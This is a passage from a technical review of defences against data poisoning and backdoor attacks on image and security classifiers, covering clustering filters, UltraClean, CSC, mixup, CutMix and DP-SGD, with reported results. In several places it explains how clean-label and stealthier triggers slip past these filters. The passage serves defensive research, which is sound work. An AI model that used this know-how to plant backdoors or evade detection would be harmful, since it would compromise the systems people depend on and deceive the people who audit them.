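Even if k-means isolates the poison, the defender still has to recognise it. Exclusionary reclassification, the rule that worked best in Chen and colleagues' experiments, is badly suited to clean labels. It catches mislabelled images because a model trained without them assigns them to their real class instead of their given label, but a clean-label poison's real class is its given label.

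In an invented example, a cluster contains 500 poisoned images of dogs, and a model trained without them classifies 450 as dogs, 20 as cats and the other 30 as a mix of other classes. The score l ÷ p is then 450 ÷ 20, or 22.5. That is far above the default threshold of 1, so the defender concludes that the cluster is legitimate and keeps all 500 images. Raising the threshold enough to catch this poison wouldn't help much, because it would also flag eight of the ten clean classes in Chen and colleagues' experiments, which scored below 22.5.

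The score can stay above 1 even if the new model does badly. Turner and colleagues altered their images to be hard to recognise, so a model trained without them might get most of them wrong. If it classifies only 150 of the 500 as dogs and spreads the other 350 evenly over the remaining nine classes, each of those classes receives about 39 images and the score is still about 3.9. The score falls below 1 only if a single wrong class receives more of the images than the correct one.

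Saha and colleagues' attack uses poisons that have nearly the same features as triggered images of the source class. If the victim retrains only the last layer of a pretrained network, a new model trained without the poisons should assign many of them to the source class, and the reclassification rule would then flag them. This is less likely when the whole network is trained from scratch, because its features are different.

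Guo et al. raise the same objection to another defence, Cluster Impurity, which blurs the images in each cluster to remove the trigger and checks whether the network's classification changes. They argue that this can't work on clean-label poison because the blurred image still belongs to its labelled class, so the prediction stays the same.

The relative size rule doesn't have this problem. It doesn't depend on what the images show, so it would flag a small cluster of clean-label poison as readily as any other small cluster. But it works only if k-means isolates the poison, and Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that k-means often fails to do so.

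### Clustering by density and testing the cluster's effect

Guo et al. still assume that poisoned images cluster together, but they replace both k-means and the rules for judging the clusters. Their defence, CCA-UD, uses the density-based algorithm DBSCAN, which counts each point's neighbours within a fixed distance and joins crowded neighbourhoods into clusters. The defender doesn't choose the number of clusters in advance, and a small, dense group can form its own cluster beside a much larger one. A class can therefore split into several natural clusters without hiding the poison.

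The defender then tests how each cluster's distinctive features affect the network. For a suspect cluster in the dog class, the defender averages the cluster's features and subtracts the average features of some trusted dog images. If the cluster is poisoned, most of what remains should be the trigger's effect. The defender adds this difference to the features of clean images from the other classes. If the network then misclassifies a large share of them, the cluster is poisoned. Unlike reclassification, this test doesn't depend on whether the poisoned images have the right label.

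Guo et al. tested CCA-UD against clean-label and dirty-label attacks on handwritten digits, traffic signs, clothing, CIFAR-10 and faces. The triggers included brightness ramps, sinusoidal patterns and small squares. They report that CCA-UD outperformed earlier methods in every case. Its main extra requirement is a small set of trusted images for every class, which activation clustering was designed not to need.

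### Clustering the inputs of security classifiers

Many classifiers for malware and network traffic use decision trees, which have no hidden layer to provide activations. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) therefore clusters examples by their input features. The method uses only the most influential features, 4 out of about 1,100 for network traffic and 16 out of about 2,300 for malware, because a trigger that uses unimportant features usually fails. It also clusters only the examples labelled benign, because the attacker wants malicious examples to pass as benign and can't change the labels, so the poison must be among them.

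The defender assumes that the largest cluster is clean and trains a model on it and all the malicious examples. The defender then measures the model's loss on each remaining cluster, adds the 5% of clusters with the lowest loss to the training data and trains again. This repeats until the training data contain 80% of the clusters, and the defender discards the rest. As in exclusionary reclassification, the defender tests each cluster with a model that was not trained on it. But ranking by loss uses more information than counting labels, because a model can assign an example to the right class and still have a higher loss on it than on ordinary examples.

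On a botnet detection task, the attack succeeded between 51% and 88% of the time against an undefended model, with 0.1% to 5% of the training data poisoned. Filtering reduced this to between 0% and 6.5%. On malware, filtering reduced the success rate from between 25% and 99% to between 6% and 21%. Severi and colleagues summarise this as a reduction of up to 90%. Filtering hurt model performance more on botnet detection, where the F1 score afterwards was between 86% and 97%, depending on the poison rate. More poison passed the filter when the attacker used a stealthier trigger that imitated normal traffic, although that attack was also weaker without the filter.

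Severi and colleagues tried to save some of the discarded data by replacing the influential features in suspect clusters with values from clean examples. This produced fewer false alarms than deleting the clusters but was much less safe. On malware with 2% poison, the attack succeeded 68% of the time after this repair, compared with 59% with no defence. They also concede, without having tested it, that an attacker could keep the poisons from clustering together by building the trigger partly from unimportant features, though the attack would probably succeed less often.

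### Filtering by sensitivity to denoising

Zhao and Lao (2023), in *UltraClean*, give up clustering. Their premise is that a trigger or perturbation adds noise that doesn't match the image, and that the network amplifies this noise as it passes through the layers. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and makes two smoothed copies of every image with standard denoising filters. The score for each image is

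susceptibility = ‖v − v₁‖₁ + ‖v − v₂‖₁

where v is the list of class probabilities for the original image, v₁ and v₂ are the lists for the two copies, and ‖ ‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. The defender removes a fixed share of the training set, starting with the highest scores, and retrains. This is close to Cluster Impurity, but it can register a change in the probabilities even when the predicted label stays the same.

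Zhao and Lao tested activation clustering on Turner and colleagues' attack with 2,000 CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, which is 4% of the training set and 40% of the target class. The third column below is calculated from their detection rates.

| Share of training set removed | Poison found | Poisons left | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2,000 | 99.98% | 87.73% |
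| 10% | 88.80% | 224 | 74.95% | 87.29% |
| 20% | 94.65% | 107 | 52.94% | 86.66% |
| 30% | 97.40% | 52 | 1.59% | 85.00% |

A filter that finds almost 95% of the poison can still leave a backdoor that works more than half the time. The detection rate alone is a poor guide to safety when the attacker uses far more poison than the backdoor needs. The defender also doesn't know the right share to remove, and removing 20% instead of 30% makes a large difference here.

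UltraClean worked best on the hidden-trigger attack. With 400 poisoned images in the full ImageNet dataset, it removed 4% of the data, including 83.5% of the poison. This lowered attack success from 48% to zero with almost no loss of accuracy. In Saha and colleagues' experiments, spectral signatures had found none of this attack's poison in eight of ten target classes.

The results for SIG on traffic signs are harder to attribute to detection. Removing 30% of the data eliminated only 40% of the poison, not much more than the 30% expected from random deletion, and removing 10% eliminated 9%. The stripes are fairly smooth, so denoising probably changes them less. Yet attack success fell from 52% to 2%, while clean accuracy fell from 95% to 89%. Most of the poison was still in the training set, so some of the fall in attack success may come from damage to training. Comparing these results with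 random deletion of the same amount of data would help settle this.

Zhao and Lao also tested an attacker who makes fainter alterations to evade the filter. After filtering, seven such variants of Turner and colleagues' attack still succeeded between 22% and 48% of the time. Filtering had reduced the success rate of two of the stronger original versions to about 1%.

### Looking for clusters early in training

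Activation clustering uses a fully trained network, whereas Cluster Segregation Concealment (CSC), a defence by Shi and colleagues, records activations after each of the first ten passes through the training data. CSC reduces the activations to a few dimensions and runs DBSCAN on all classes together. According to Shi and colleagues, the clean images still form one dominant cluster this early in training, and the poison has already separated from it. CSC treats a smaller cluster as suspicious if it contains either a single class or every class, and it pools the suspects from all ten passes because the result from any single pass is unreliable.

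CSC keeps the suspected images but gives them a new label, an eleventh class for CIFAR-10, and retrains only the network's last layer. The network can still detect the trigger, but it now assigns triggered images to the extra class instead of the attacker's target. Because CSC discards no data, any clean images the defender wrongly flagged have still helped to train the earlier layers.

Against SIG on CIFAR-10, CSC detected 94.2% of the poison and flagged no clean images. Attack success fell from 99.35% to 0.03%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.79% to 93.67%. Against Turner and colleagues' attack, CSC detected 99.3% of the poison and again flagged no clean images, and attack success fell from 89.47% to zero. Results on traffic signs were similar. In a test with BadNets, CSC increased training time from 29 minutes to about 35.

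These detection rates are far better than those of activation clustering in the same experiments, but they come from only two clean-label attacks out of twelve. The set doesn't include the hidden-trigger attack, Sleeper Agent or the checkerboard attack that needs only 20 images. CSC also flags an ordinary class such as trucks as poison if that class separates from the others within the first ten passes, because it then forms a smaller cluster containing a single class.

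## Mixup and CutMix: diluting poison by blending training examples

Mixup treats every training image alike, so it doesn't depend on telling poisoned images from clean ones. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *mixup* to make classifiers more accurate, and its use against poison came later.

### How mixup blends images and labels

Mixup draws two images at random from the training set and trains the network on a weighted average of them:

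blended image = λ × first image + (1 − λ) × second image

blended label = λ × first label + (1 − λ) × second label

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. A label here is a list with one number per class, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If λ is 0.7, a dog and a truck produce a picture in which every pixel value comes 70% from the dog and 30% from the truck. The label is 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "truck". The cross-entropy loss is then

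loss = −0.7 × log p(dog) − 0.3 × log p(truck)

and it is lowest when the network gives those two classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

Zhang and colleagues draw λ from a Beta distribution whose shape depends on a parameter α. When α is close to zero, λ is nearly always close to 0 or 1, and mixup is almost the same as ordinary training. When α is 1, every value of λ is equally likely. Large values of α produce blends close to half and half, which made the network underfit on ImageNet.

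With α set to 1, mixup reduced test error on CIFAR-10 from 5.6% to 4.2% for a version of ResNet-18, and from 3.8% to 2.7% for a larger network. Mixup may therefore improve a defender's clean accuracy, whereas activation clustering and DP-SGD usually reduce it. Mixup also adds only a few lines of code and very little computing time.

K-way mixup extends the same formula to k images, with weights that add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues found that mixing three or more images took more computation without making the classifier more accurate. A defender might still want a larger k, because it makes each poisoned image a smaller part of the blend.

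Two papers with overlapping authors tested this idea. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two weights. *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) defines mixup with equal weights of 1/k, which makes it easier to analyse mathematically, and uses that analysis to prove a privacy guarantee for mixup with added noise.

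In the 2020 paper, two-way mixup hardly changed clean accuracy (91.50%, against 92.08% without it), but four-way mixup lowered it to 87.45%. An average of four photographs looks very different from the single photographs in the test set.

### What blending does to the poison

Suppose the attacker has poisoned 1% of the training set. A blend of k randomly chosen images contains at least one poison with probability

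1 − (1 − 0.01)^k

With equal weights, blending also divides the poison's perturbation by k. If the attacker used the full 16/255, the network sees the following:

| Mixture width (k) | Blends with at least one poison | Weight of the poison's label | Perturbation in the blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no mixup) | 1.0% | 100% | 16/255 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 50% | 8/255 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 25% | 4/255 |

The poison thus appears more often but more faintly. A batch of 128 contains about 1.3 poisoned images on average without mixup, and about 5 blends containing poison with k = 4. The average amount of perturbation per training example stays the same, because the perturbation appears k times as often at 1/k of its strength. Dilution can therefore help only if weakening the perturbation reduces its effect more than proportionally, so that two half-strength poisons affect the network less than one at full strength.

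Diluting the perturbation may reduce attack success disproportionately. Sleeper Agent's success rate fell from 85% to 37% when Souri and colleagues halved its perturbation bound from 16/255 to 8/255. But they kept the number of poisoned images at 500 and the labels at full weight, so the result doesn't predict what two-way mixup would do.

Random weights dilute the poison less evenly. If λ is equally likely to take any value, a poisoned image in a two-way blend has a 25% chance of keeping more than three-quarters of its strength. In a four-way blend with random weights from the distribution in the 2020 paper, the chance is only 1.6%. When the weights are random, blending more images therefore also helps the defender by making nearly intact poisons rare.

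### Why mixup might work, and why it might not

A poisoning attack depends on a small group of altered images. Borgnia and colleagues hypothesised in 2021 that averaging these with other images, most of them clean, would weaken the attack.

The 2020 paper emphasises the shape of the boundaries between classes. To get one particular image misclassified without affecting others, an attacker needs an irregular boundary, with a small pocket of one class inside the region of another, which the paper calls gerrymandering. Mixup trains the network to change its output gradually between any two training images, which leaves less room for such pockets. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, networks trained this way made fewer errors on inputs between training images, and their outputs were less sensitive to small changes in the input.

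This second argument fits targeted poisoning better than backdoors. A backdoor changes the network's prediction for a whole class of triggered images, and the network can learn to give a higher "dog" score when more of the trigger is present without forming an irregular decision boundary.

Mixup also makes networks less likely to memorise false labels. Zhang and colleagues gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels. A network with ordinary training eventually learned nearly all of them, and its test error rose to 16.6%. With strong mixup (α = 8), the network's predictions differed from 86% of the false labels, and its final test error was 6.4%. This result may not carry over to clean-label poison, because its labels are correct and its trigger always appears with the same label, a consistent pattern that random labels lack.

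The main objection to mixup is that the trigger survives blending and stays linked to the target label. Suppose every dog image in the training set has a patch in the corner. A blend of 60% dog and 40% truck shows the patch at 60% strength and has a label of 0.6 for "dog". The patch's strength matches the label's weight at any blending ratio. Mixup is meant to teach the network proportional relationships like this, so it may teach the backdoor just as well as ordinary training does.

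*Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) supports part of the objection by proving that, under mild conditions, a classifier that minimises the mixup loss also minimises the ordinary training loss. Such a classifier still fits every original image, including the poisoned ones. The theorem doesn't show whether it recognises a poisoned dog by the dog or by the patch, and it describes the ideal solution, which real training may not reach.

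Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, agree that mixing leaves the trigger pattern intact, but see a benefit in how it changes the labels. The trigger would otherwise appear only with the target label, and mixup pairs it with parts of every other label too. For two-way mixup with equal weights on CIFAR-10, blends that contain a poisoned image have an average label of 55% for the target class and 5% for each of the other nine. For four-way mixup (k = 4), these fall to 32.5% for the target class and rise to 7.5% for each of the others.

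The link to the target class is weaker but still easy to learn. It also gets relatively stronger as the number of classes grows. With 100 classes and k = 2, the target class has an average weight of 50.5%, and each of the others has 0.5%. Mixup should therefore protect less well on datasets with many classes, and Wang and colleagues' experimental results are consistent with this.

### How CutMix cuts images up

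CutMix combines two images by pasting a rectangle from one onto the other:

blended image = M × first image + (1 − M) × second image

Here M is a mask that is 0 inside a randomly placed rectangle and 1 everywhere else, and the multiplication works pixel by pixel. Each pixel therefore comes at full strength from exactly one of the images. CutMix combines the labels as mixup does, with λ as the first image's share of the area. The rectangle's sides are √(1 − λ) times those of the image. For a 32 by 32 image with λ = 0.75, the rectangle measures 16 by 16 pixels and covers a quarter of the image.

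This breaks the proportion between patch and label that mixup preserves, so the patch becomes a poor predictor of the label. If a piece of truck covers the patch on a dog, the label is still 0.75 "dog", but the patch is gone and the network has to recognise the dog itself. If the rectangle comes from the dog and contains the patch, the whole patch appears at full strength in an image labelled only 0.25 "dog".

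CutMix can also cut through the patch. If the patch is 4 by 4 pixels near the middle of a CIFAR-10 image and the rectangle is 16 by 16, about two-thirds of the rectangle's possible positions miss the patch, a sixth cover it completely and slightly less than a fifth cut through it.

CutMix works less well against a perturbation that covers the whole image. Any piece of a poisoned image contains its share of the perturbation at full strength, and the label is weighted by the size of the piece. Repetitive triggers, such as checkerboards, are particularly hard to break up because the pattern survives in each piece. CutMix can still disrupt an attack that needs the whole image intact. But against gradient matching, which also spreads its perturbations over the whole image, it gave less protection than mixup when the attacker did not prepare for either defence.

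### Tests with a visible patch

Both Borgnia papers tested the simplest clean-label backdoor on CIFAR-10, with a random 4 by 4 patch as the trigger. The experimenters patched either 10% or all of the target class's 5,000 images, trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, and measured how often it assigned patched images from one other class to the target class.

| Share of target class patched | Defence | Attack success, 2020 | Clean accuracy, 2020 | Attack success, 2021 | Clean accuracy, 2021 |
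|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 57% | 94% | 45.6% | 94.3% |
| 10% | Mixup | 42% | 95% | 23.9% | 94.4% |
| 10% | CutMix | 23% | 95% | 7.0% | 95.1% |
| 100% | None | 100% | 85% | 98.3% | 85.0% |
| 100% | Mixup | 100% | 85% | 99.8% | 85.3% |
| 100% | CutMix | 36% | 94% | 14.1% | 94.2% |

In the lower half of the table, clean accuracy without a defence fell by about nine points when the attacker patched the whole class. Each class makes up ten percent of the CIFAR-10 test set, so the network had probably lost nearly all ability to recognise that class without the patch. Mixup did not help, as expected from the objection about proportional patches and labels. CutMix restored almost all of the lost accuracy, which is good evidence that the network trained with it had learned to recognise the class by something other than the patch.

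When only 10% of the class had the patch, mixup also reduced attack success. The network still had 4,500 images of the class without a patch, so it had to learn the class's ordinary features anyway. In the same 2021 test, activation clustering left attack success at 44.0% and lowered clean accuracy to 89.4%.

The two papers rank the defences in the same order but differ on how well they work. At the 10% rate, mixup removed about a quarter of the attack's success in the 2020 paper and almost half in the 2021 paper. CutMix removed about 60% in 2020 and 85% in 2021. The 2021 figures are more reliable because they are averages of twenty runs rather than four. The runs used different pairs of classes, so a few easy or difficult pairs could account for much of the gap. The mixing weights may also have differed, because the 2020 paper drew them at random and the 2021 paper defines mixup with equal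 ones.

Without a defence, the attack worked better here than a plain patch did for Turner and colleagues, who found it nearly useless for most classes. Patch size may partly explain this. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that backdoor success rises strongly with patch size, and Turner and colleagues' original patch was 3 by 3 pixels.

### Tests on the Turner and hidden-trigger attacks

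Borgnia and colleagues also tested two more sophisticated clean-label backdoors in 2021, using the software and settings of Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark.

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | 65% | 45% | 25% | 15% |
| Hidden trigger (Saha and colleagues) | 60% | 55% | 20% | 10% |

Borgnia and colleagues report no clean accuracy alongside these success rates. Each rate comes from 20 trials and is a multiple of 5%, which fits Schwarzschild and colleagues' scoring, where each trial tests one triggered image and either succeeds or fails. If Borgnia and colleagues scored trials this way, the Turner attack succeeded in 13 trials without a defence, 5 with mixup and 3 with CutMix. Both defences very probably helped, but a difference of two trials is too small to show that CutMix is better than mixup.

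In Schwarzschild and colleagues' version of the Turner attack, the victim trains a small ResNet from scratch on CIFAR-10, including 500 poisoned images. In their version of the hidden-trigger attack, the victim retrains only the last layer of a pretrained AlexNet variant, on data that include 800 poisoned images. The hidden-trigger result is therefore evidence about fine-tuning, and is weak evidence of how mixup or CutMix would do against the same attack in from-scratch training.

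Both attacks are also fragile. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured 86% success for the Turner attack and 69% for the hidden trigger in set-ups close to the original ones. In their stricter benchmark, which used a bound of 8/255 and different networks, these rates fell to 1% and 2.67% in from-scratch training without any defence. Borgnia and colleagues' undefended rates are much closer to the first figures, which suggests that they used the set-ups more favourable to the attacker. This was sensible, because testing a defence against an attack that already fails reveals little about the defence.

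CutMix reduced the hidden-trigger attack's success from 60% to 10%, even though the attack's training images contain no patch for it to cut. The likely reason is that the attack depends on feature collision. Replacing a quarter of a poisoned image, or averaging it with another, changes its features, so they probably no longer match those of triggered source-class images.

### Tests on feature collision against a single image

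Borgnia and colleagues tested this more directly with two targeted poisoning attacks. Poison Frogs moves each poisoned image's features close to those of the attacker's chosen test image. Convex Polytope arranges the poisoned images' features around those of the chosen image, so that the chosen image's features are a weighted average of theirs. If the network's last layer assigns all the poisoned images to one class, it must assign the chosen image to that class too.

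| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs | 80% | 45% | 5% | 5% |
| Convex Polytope | 95% | 75% | 70% | 50% |

These are poison success rates over 20 trials, and both attacks target fine-tuning. In the standard set-up for Poison Frogs, the victim trains a whole pretrained network for 20 more passes through the data, while for Convex Polytope the victim retrains only the last layer. Borgnia and colleagues attribute the difference in results to how the attacks place their poison. Poison Frogs optimises each image separately, so disturbing the images individually is enough to counter it. Convex Polytope surrounds the chosen image with poisons, which can still enclose it after each has moved a little.

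Simpler changes to training can also greatly weaken these attacks. When Schwarzschild and colleagues trained with SGD, random crops and horizontal flips, all common practice, attack success fell from 92% to 51% for Poison Frogs and from 88% to about 19% for Convex Polytope. The Convex Polytope result is lower than what either mixup or CutMix achieved in Borgnia and colleagues' test, though the experiments are not directly comparable. Some of the apparent benefit of blending may come simply from altering the poisoned images, which random crops also do.

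### Later tests without labels

Researchers later tried CutMix in self-supervised learning, where a network first learns from unlabelled images to represent two altered copies of the same image similarly. The developer then trains a simple classifier on these representations with a small number of labels. An attacker can plant a backdoor by putting a patch on unlabelled images of the target class. Most filters can't help here because they sort the training set by label.

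In *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) used i-CutMix, a version of CutMix that needs no labels. They trained on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and added a patch covering about 5% of the image to half or all of the target class's images. The attack success rates below are averages over ten target classes.

| Network and training method | Share of training set poisoned | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, i-CutMix | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, i-CutMix |
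|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, MoCo-v3 | 0.5% | 34.5% | 4.9% | 70.6% | 75.6% |
| ViT-B, MoCo-v3 | 1.0% | 51.2% | 8.8% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| ResNet-18, MoCo-v2 | 0.5% | 14.2% | 2.5% | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-18, BYOL | 0.5% | 42.0% | 7.4% | 66.5% | 67.0% |

In every case, i-CutMix cut the attack's success rate by more than 80% without reducing clean accuracy. Some of the backdoor remained, because the defended models still assigned more patched images to the target class than the roughly 0.5% that unpoisoned models did. i-CutMix raised the accuracy of an unpoisoned ViT-B by the same five points, so the accuracy gain did not come from removing the backdoor.

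Tejankar and colleagues also tested which part of i-CutMix protects the network, using one target class, Rottweilers. The figures below are calculated from their counts of misclassified images.

| Change to training | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 70.5% |
| Full i-CutMix | 5.4% | 75.6% |
| Paste pieces of other images, but do not blend the training targets | 2.1% | 71.4% |
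| Paste black boxes | 26.9% | 71.5% |
| Paste boxes of random noise | 29.9% | 70.5% |

A black box can hide or slice the patch as well as a piece of another image can, yet it hardly helped, so cutting the patch apart can't be the main reason for the protection in this experiment. Tejankar and colleagues think that pieces of other images force the network to rely on the whole picture, because any small region might come from another image. They also found that individual patches of clean images had much less influence on networks trained with i-CutMix.

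Pasting sometimes puts the trigger onto an unrelated image. If the training label doesn't account for the pasted piece, the network learns that the trigger is irrelevant. This may be why the version without blended labels had the lowest attack success, although testing one target class isn't enough to be sure.

The same paper proposes a filter, PatchSearch, that looks for images containing a small region with unusual influence. On the ViT-B with 0.5% poison, PatchSearch reduced attack success to 0.8%. Adding i-CutMix reduced it to 0.4%, with a clean accuracy of 75.2%. In *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*, Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023) also found that i-CutMix improved the results of filtering, in tests with one target class.

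But PatchSearch did much worse when Qian and colleagues reran it on the same kind of data. Only 5.4% of the images it removed were poisoned, compared with 48.3% in the original experiments. i-CutMix alone gave higher accuracy than PatchSearch and kept attack success low. i-CutMix also can't discard clean images by mistake.

### A 2025 test with whole-image triggers

CutMix should work best against patch triggers like the ones in those experiments. Wang and colleagues tested mixup against Mosaic, a repetitive clean-label trigger that covers the whole image. They used semi-supervised learning, in which the developer labels a few images and the network labels the rest as it trains. The attacker poisoned 0.2% of the data, all of it unlabelled.

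This version of mixup relies on the labelled images being clean. It blends each unlabelled image with a labelled one and, unlike ordinary mixup, always gives the labelled image at least half of the weight, so that the model associates a trigger in the unlabelled image more with the labelled image's class than with the target class.

On CIFAR-10, this mixup alone reduced attack success from 93.8% to 26.7% and clean accuracy from 94.2% to 93.9%. On CIFAR-100, attack success fell only from 91.8% to 53.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 71.1% to 70.4%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to CIFAR-100's larger number of classes, because with more classes the trigger appears relatively more often with the target class than with any other.

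One defence combines mixup with two stronger measures, blurring the images and training the network on which classes an image does not belong to. On CIFAR-10, those two measures without mixup reduced attack success to 0.4%, but clean accuracy fell to 84.1%. Adding mixup raised clean accuracy to 93.4%, while attack success rose slightly to 2.5%.

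## Differentially private SGD: limiting what one example can teach

Unlike mixup, DP-SGD leaves the images unchanged and limits how far each one can move the network's parameters. Abadi and colleagues introduced it in 2016 to protect privacy. If no single record has much influence on a model, nobody can reliably tell from the model whether that record was in the training data. The same limit should restrict an attacker who controls only a few training examples.

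### One training step

DP-SGD replaces each step of ordinary SGD with the following procedure:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
2. Clip each gradient, shortening it to length C if it is longer than that.
3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add random noise to the sum.
5. Divide by the number of examples in the batch, B, and take the step.

In symbols, this is

clipped gradient = gradient ÷ max(1, length of gradient ÷ C)

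new θ = old θ − η × (sum of clipped gradients + noise) ÷ B

The noise consists of one random number per parameter, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ × C. The developer chooses both the clipping norm C and the noise multiplier σ. The noise has to grow with C to hide each example's contribution, because a larger C allows a larger contribution.

Clipping shortens a gradient but does not change its direction. With 100 examples in the batch and C set to 1, it has these effects:

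| Length of one example's gradient | Contribution to the average, ordinary SGD | Contribution after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

If the first row is a poisoned image and the second a typical clean one, the poisoned image has four times the clean image's influence before clipping and the same influence after. If the poisoned image is in the last row instead, clipping leaves its gradient unchanged but shortens the clean image's, so the poisoned image's influence rises from a tenth of the clean image's to half.

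With σ = 1, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.01 in any given direction, which is also the most that one example can contribute. Suppose training makes 50 passes through 50,000 images in 25,000 steps. One poisoned image takes part in 50 of these steps. If its gradient always had the full clipped length and pointed the same way, its contributions would add up to 0.5, before multiplying by the learning rate. The noise partly cancels out from step to step, but its sum over all the steps still has a standard deviation of about 1.6 in that direction, which is enough to hide the image's contribution.

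The contributions of 500 such images would add up to 250, far more than the noise. Real poisons have less effect because their gradients shrink and change direction during training, and the gradients of the clean images counteract them.

### Whether poisoned examples have unusual gradients

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, argue that across different attacks, the gradients of poisoned examples are larger than those of clean examples and point in different directions. A defender who could reduce both differences would not need to find the poison or know which attack produced it. They call reducing these differences gradient shaping, and they tested DP-SGD as an existing way to do it.

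They measured the differences on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. In one experiment they overlaid coats on pictures of dresses and kept the label "dress". The gradients of these pictures were longer than those of clean pictures and tended to point the opposite way, more consistently when the coat was more visible. In another experiment they put a white square on 1% of the pictures, taken from any class, and labelled them "coat". These dirty-label backdoor images also had much longer gradients at first, but by the end of training the ratio of poisoned to clean gradient lengths had moved towards zero because the network had learned the backdoor. Clipping would no longer have limited the influence of those images.

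The argument is weaker for clean-label poison, because a correctly labelled image need not start with the high loss, and therefore the large gradient, of a mislabelled one. For example, the loss on Turner and colleagues' poisons was no higher than on clean images, so clipping should not shrink the poisons' gradients any more than clean ones.

Other clean-label attacks, such as Sleeper Agent, rely on long gradients. Hong and colleagues also measured the gradients in a successful Poison Frogs attack on a single test image. The poison's gradient was on average 7.46 times as long as a clean one. With DP-SGD the ratio fell to 1.14, and the attack on the same image failed. The network had learned the clean data before it was trained on the poison, which makes clean gradients short and the poison's gradient stand out more than it would in training from scratch.

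DP-SGD has less effect on the direction of the gradients. Hong and colleagues suggest that noise keeps the gradients of several poisons from pointing the same way. But the standard algorithm adds noise once, to the sum of the gradients, after the poisons' gradients have reinforced one another. The noise can mask the poisons' combined gradient if it is small, but can't turn it towards the clean gradients.

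### Tests on one poisoned image and on several

Hong and colleagues tested DP-SGD against Poison Frogs with an attacker who knew the network and its parameters. They trained each network on clean data for 100 passes, then retrained it for 50 passes with the poison included. For each chosen test image, the attacker could try up to 100 different poisons, one at a time. The test was demanding because the attack counted as a success if any of these poisons caused a misclassification at any point during retraining.

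| Data and network | Clipping norm C | Noise multiplier σ | Poison success | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100, logistic regression | No clipping | 0 | 46.58% | – |
| Purchase-100, logistic regression | 0.1 | 0 | 9.33% | Under 10% |
| Purchase-100, logistic regression | 4 | 0.01 | 8.97% | Under 10% |
| FashionMNIST, small fully connected network | 1 | 0 | 1.33% | 4% |
| FashionMNIST, small fully connected network | 2 | 0.8 | 0% | Under 10% |
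| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | No clipping | 0 | 50.00% | – |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 0.1 | 0 | 21.00% | 48% |

(Purchase-100 is a set of customers' shopping records in 100 classes.) On CIFAR-10, the network lost almost half of its accuracy with clipping alone. With a noise multiplier of 0.4, it had about the same protection, 21.21%, but lost only 15% of its accuracy. This is surprising because noise normally reduces accuracy. A looser clipping norm in the noisy runs may explain the difference.

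Most of the protection in these tests came from clipping, and several of the best results used little or no noise. Models trained this way have no meaningful privacy guarantee. Epsilon, which measures the strength of the guarantee, is infinite without noise, and at σ = 0.01 the noise is a hundredth of the most one example can contribute. Hong and colleagues did not track epsilon because they used DP-SGD only to shape gradients. Their results are therefore evidence about clipping and noise, not about privacy guarantees.

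Clipping alone failed once the attacker could use several poisons together. On Purchase-100, the attack then succeeded at least 94.67% of the time, whatever the clipping norm. When Hong and colleagues tightened the norm from 8 to 0.1, the average number of poisons needed rose only from 1.08 to 5.43. Adding a lot of noise stopped or nearly stopped the attack, but the models lost most of their accuracy. With σ = 0.4, poison success against logistic regression fell to 7.14% and the model lost 75% of its accuracy. With σ = 1, success against a small neural network fell to zero and the network lost 61% of its accuracy.

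Hong and colleagues also used Purchase-100 to test the case where a developer starts from a model that someone else has trained. They applied DP-SGD's clipping and noise only in the first, clean stage of training, and used ordinary training once the poison was present. A single poison then succeeded for 13 of 78 test examples, compared with 34 of 73 without DP-SGD at either stage. An attacker with several poisons still succeeded every time, but needed an average of 3.47 instead of 1.79.

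Hong and colleagues also tested DP-SGD's clipping and noise, with a different optimiser, against attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy. When they randomly flipped labels, clipping reduced the accuracy loss from 2.8% to 1.1%, but adding noise increased it again. Against a stronger attack, clipping at C = 2 increased the loss from 17.8% to 21.7%. That attack's 4,320 poisons were copies of three images, one of which appeared 3,970 times. Clipping limits each example's gradient, so it does little against an attacker who can repeat the same gradient thousands of times.

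None of these DP-SGD experiments used a backdoor. The paper used the patched pictures of clothing only to study gradients. Later papers have still cited it as evidence that DP-SGD works poorly against backdoors, which is one source of confusion in this literature.

### Clipping the whole batch instead of each example

Many image networks, including the usual ResNet-18, use batch normalisation, which is incompatible with per-example clipping. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance over the current batch, so the network's computation for one image depends on the other images in the batch. If an attacker changes one image, the gradients of all the others change too, so no single gradient contains everything that image contributes.

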